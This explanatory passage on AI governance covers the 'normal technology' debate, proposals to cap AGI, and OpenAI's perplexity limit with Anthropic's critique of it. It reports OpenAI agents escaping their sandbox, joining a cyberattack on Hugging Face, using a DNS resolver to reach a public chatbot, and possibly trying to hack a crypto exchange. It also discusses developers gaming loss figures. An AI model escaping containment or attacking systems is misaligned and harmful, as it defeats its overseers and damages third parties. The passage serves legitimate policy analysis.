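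Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that intelligence alone achieves less than people assume. We are far more powerful than our ancestors of 5,000 years ago, though our brains are much the same, because we have better tools and institutions. AI is now one of those tools, so an AI should be compared with people who use AI. On some tasks, greater intelligence also adds little. Deeper calculation improves chess play almost without limit, but accidents that nobody could foresee can decide an election, and they predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting such events. Even an AI that designed the perfect railway would have to buy land from thousands of owners, some of whom would refuse to sell.

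Reaching AGI would therefore not change much on the day it happened. In the newsletter post "AGI is not a milestone", Narayanan and Kapoor say there is "no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". A laboratory that built an AGI would still have to turn it into products, and other people would have to learn to use them. The first atomic bomb test, by contrast, left no doubt that the bomb worked, and the military consequences came within weeks.

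Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their working time telling AI what to do and checking that it does so. In terms of the relationship stages, they expect integration to last.

### How well does this fit 2026?

The claim about milestones had a rough test in September 2026, when two industry leaders announced that AGI had arrived. Two months later, US unemployment was 4.0 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted this, but it is weak evidence for their view, because Astra may not be an AGI and, if effects take decades, two months of data could hardly have counted against it. Genewein and colleagues, who take superintelligence much more seriously, also doubt that AGI would bring one great change. They think a series of large changes may be more likely, as AI produces breakthroughs in one field after another.

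Other events are harder to reconcile with slow effects. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes how, in July, thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox, a sealed digital environment for testing. Hundreds of them joined a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later acknowledged dozens more incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. OpenAI was still testing these agents and no customer had adopted them, so slow adoption cannot delay this kind of harm.

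A proponent of the normal-technology view could fairly say of the July incident that hacking is a familiar problem and that OpenAI did shut the agents down. But this reply assumes that cyber defenders will keep up as the agents improve.

AI research also avoids most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. An AI company can adopt its own tools without waiting for a regulator or a cautious customer, as Anthropic has done by letting AI write most of its code. A few companies could therefore get close to superintelligence while most of the economy is still learning to use older models. The normal-technology argument explains well why jobs have changed slowly so far, but it gives much less reason to think that the capability stages will stop.

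*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts roughly this division. It says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but it denies that AI must be like earlier technologies just because its impacts arrive gradually. This objection is correct, because gradual change can still end in replacement, as it did when motor vehicles took over the work of horses.

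The disagreement matters for policy. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient to accidents and misuse. They think that if AI turned out to be a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse, for example by concentrating AI in a few licensed companies. The critic thinks AI is not normal and expects it to transform human life, but still opposes a general slowdown, because adversaries might improve their weapons while the United States held back its defences.

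### Tools without the dangerous combination

Aguirre wants to stop the sequence before AGI, not just before superintelligence. Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and so proposes building only AI systems that don't combine all three. Under this proposal, a protein-design program can be highly intelligent if it does nothing else. A delivery robot can work alone because it only delivers parcels. An assistant with wide medical knowledge can be both general and intelligent if a doctor makes the decisions. Like Drexler's services, such tools could work together under human oversight.

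Aguirre proposes four measures:

- **Accounting.** Developers would measure and report the computation they use to train and run AI.
- **Hard caps.** Governments would limit the computation for training, so that systems could not become too powerful, and for running them, so that they could not work too fast. Laws and security features inside the chips would enforce both.
- **Liability.** Developers of systems that combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, meaning that a victim would not have to prove negligence. Makers of more limited tools would have some protection.
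- **Tiered rules.** The most dangerous systems would need extensive guarantees of safety before anyone developed them, while weaker or more specialised ones would face lighter rules.

Caps on computation look enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. But a fixed cap would get weaker every year as algorithms improved, so governments would have to keep lowering it. If the computation needed for a given performance keeps falling by two-thirds each year, after five years a developer could do under the cap what would have taken 243 times as much computation when the cap began.

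Autonomy is even harder to limit, because a customer could turn a legal tool into an agent in an afternoon. Caps on computation would not prevent this, but liability might if the law also covered customers who removed human supervision.

Aguirre would allow the stop to end if humanity understood how to build more powerful systems safely and deliberately chose to do so. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, also sets conditions. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, another of the most cited researchers in AI.

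The statement is narrower than Aguirre's proposal because it leaves companies free to build AGI. It is also brief and does not explain how to measure consensus or buy-in. A government that adopted it would have to decide, for instance, whether 55 per cent support in a poll was enough. It would also need a way to detect that a company was developing superintelligence before the company finished.

### A limit measured by perplexity

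In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested a measure, called perplexity, that could serve this purpose. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported OpenAI's own record on it. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

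Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

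Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is, on average, about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options, so lower is better.

Developers often use the logarithm of this number, which they call pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki thinks most other training methods only harness the intelligence that pretraining creates, which would make perplexity a good guide to the whole system's intelligence. A METR researcher quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that much of the recent acceleration comes from using computation more efficiently. Unlike Aguirre's caps on computation, a limit on perplexity would account for those gains.

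Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's own loss curve. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, saw three problems with using loss as a limit. The most basic is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples, which use Anthropic's scores for overall capability:

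| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that o3 had roughly the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

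OpenAI's own figures show that a limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could fail to prevent much of the progress in AI. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to push perplexity much below GPT-4's, OpenAI could still have made most of its releases up to late 2025.

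Ivanov tried to measure the effect with open-weight models, which anyone can download, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If that held for all models, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, and what now takes a year would take about 23 months. Ivanov's uncertainty range runs from 16 months to almost three years. The delay could also be shorter because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

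Kaplan also objects that developers could easily game the measure by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while it stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but a subtler one would be harder to spot, and a company might also change its training for honest reasons that happened to raise the model's perplexity.

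Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues share several of these worries but still support the limit. They think it would slow progress somewhat, and that companies could improve a flawed rule more easily than they could agree on a first one. Their main condition is that a reasonable third party decide whether a company has complied.

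### Can a stage boundary work as a rule?

A rule against crossing into superintelligence needs a test that people can apply before a model is trained. The definition of superintelligence makes the concern clear, but nobody can tell that early whether a model will meet it. Loss is easy to measure, but it doesn't indicate what a model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked on OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

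Rules often use crude measures. A voting age of 18 works tolerably well, even though some people of 16 have better political judgement than some of 60, because the mistakes are not disastrous and nobody can change their date of birth. A model's perplexity would be a less safe basis for a rule about superintelligence, because developers can change it and a single mistake could be disastrous.

Uneven abilities add to the difficulty, because a system with low average ability could still be very good at AI research and hacking. Its dangerous abilities matter more for safety than the stage it has reached. Kaplan therefore proposes tracking loss alongside a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

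OpenAI's proposal partly allows for this as well, since its first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The limit would therefore be as much about the relation between AI and people as about capability. A very capable model could pass if people could supervise it, even though a weaker one they could not supervise might have to wait. Using a capability boundary to trigger a check on whether people are still in control seems better than treating it as the point where danger begins.

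### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI had already shown that a developer can stop. On 20 September 2026, one of its agents was doing an information-search task in a sandbox without internet access. According to Kahn, the agent found it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use. It then sent queries through the resolver to a public chatbot.

北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that staff received it three minutes later. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped all use of them with tools. ChatGPT and its services for businesses kept running. OpenAI decided never to restart the training run that had produced the agent.

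The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which recommends that developers document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that, under arrangements OpenAI announced in November, training now takes place offline and a central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

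This is good evidence that the largest developers can halt their most advanced work quickly without cutting off their customers, but much weaker evidence that they could halt it for long. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every five months, a delay of 11 days is about 7 per cent of the time one doubling takes. OpenAI also chose when to resume. Its condition was that it had fixed the gap in its network controls and tested the system further, so the aim was to fix the problem and then continue.

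An earlier pause had not solved the problem. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks in late July, after the Hugging Face attack, and announced improved security on 18 August, but an agent got out again about a month later.

### Who would keep to a longer halt?

Altman and Brockman say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". A company that stops for a year could lose its customers and researchers to one that doesn't, so OpenAI wants rules that bind everyone. Earlier that month, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival laboratories, but that agreement might be difficult.

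There are some signs that rivals might cooperate. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic suspended non-essential training after its models escaped from test environments, and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. But Constantin notes that the November proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* accepts that companies would need governments to change their incentives and help with monitoring.

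Governments also compete. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and that President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If an American company agreed to stop, its own government might urge it to continue.

Even governments that wanted to stop would struggle to check whether others had stopped. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles. A trained model is a file that someone can copy to another building, and a data centre training a forbidden model may look from outside much like one running a chatbot for customers. Inspectors could track large stocks of chips, as Aguirre proposes, but would find it far harder to detect a few researchers improving algorithms with small experiments. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help to monitor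 arms control agreements, though each side would then have to trust it.

Outsiders have begun to get better access inside companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes four organisations, including METR, working within the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Outsiders can also find things a company has not reported. Kahn writes that one of the four, Transluce, said in September that it had evidence an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the weekend of the escape. These checks are useful, but they depend on a company's consent or on traces left on the public internet, so they would not reveal a secret government project.

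Repeated short pauses are therefore much more likely than a halt of several years, unless an accident frightens the main governments into acting together. A long halt would also let unused progress build up. If researchers kept improving algorithms at the usual rate during a two-year ban on large training runs, the first run afterwards could get nine times as much out of the same chips. A company that broke the ban, or anyone who stole the new methods, would have the same advantage. Larsen and colleagues accept this drawback, arguing that a temporary limit does harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and that lifting the limit gradually could reduce the jump.
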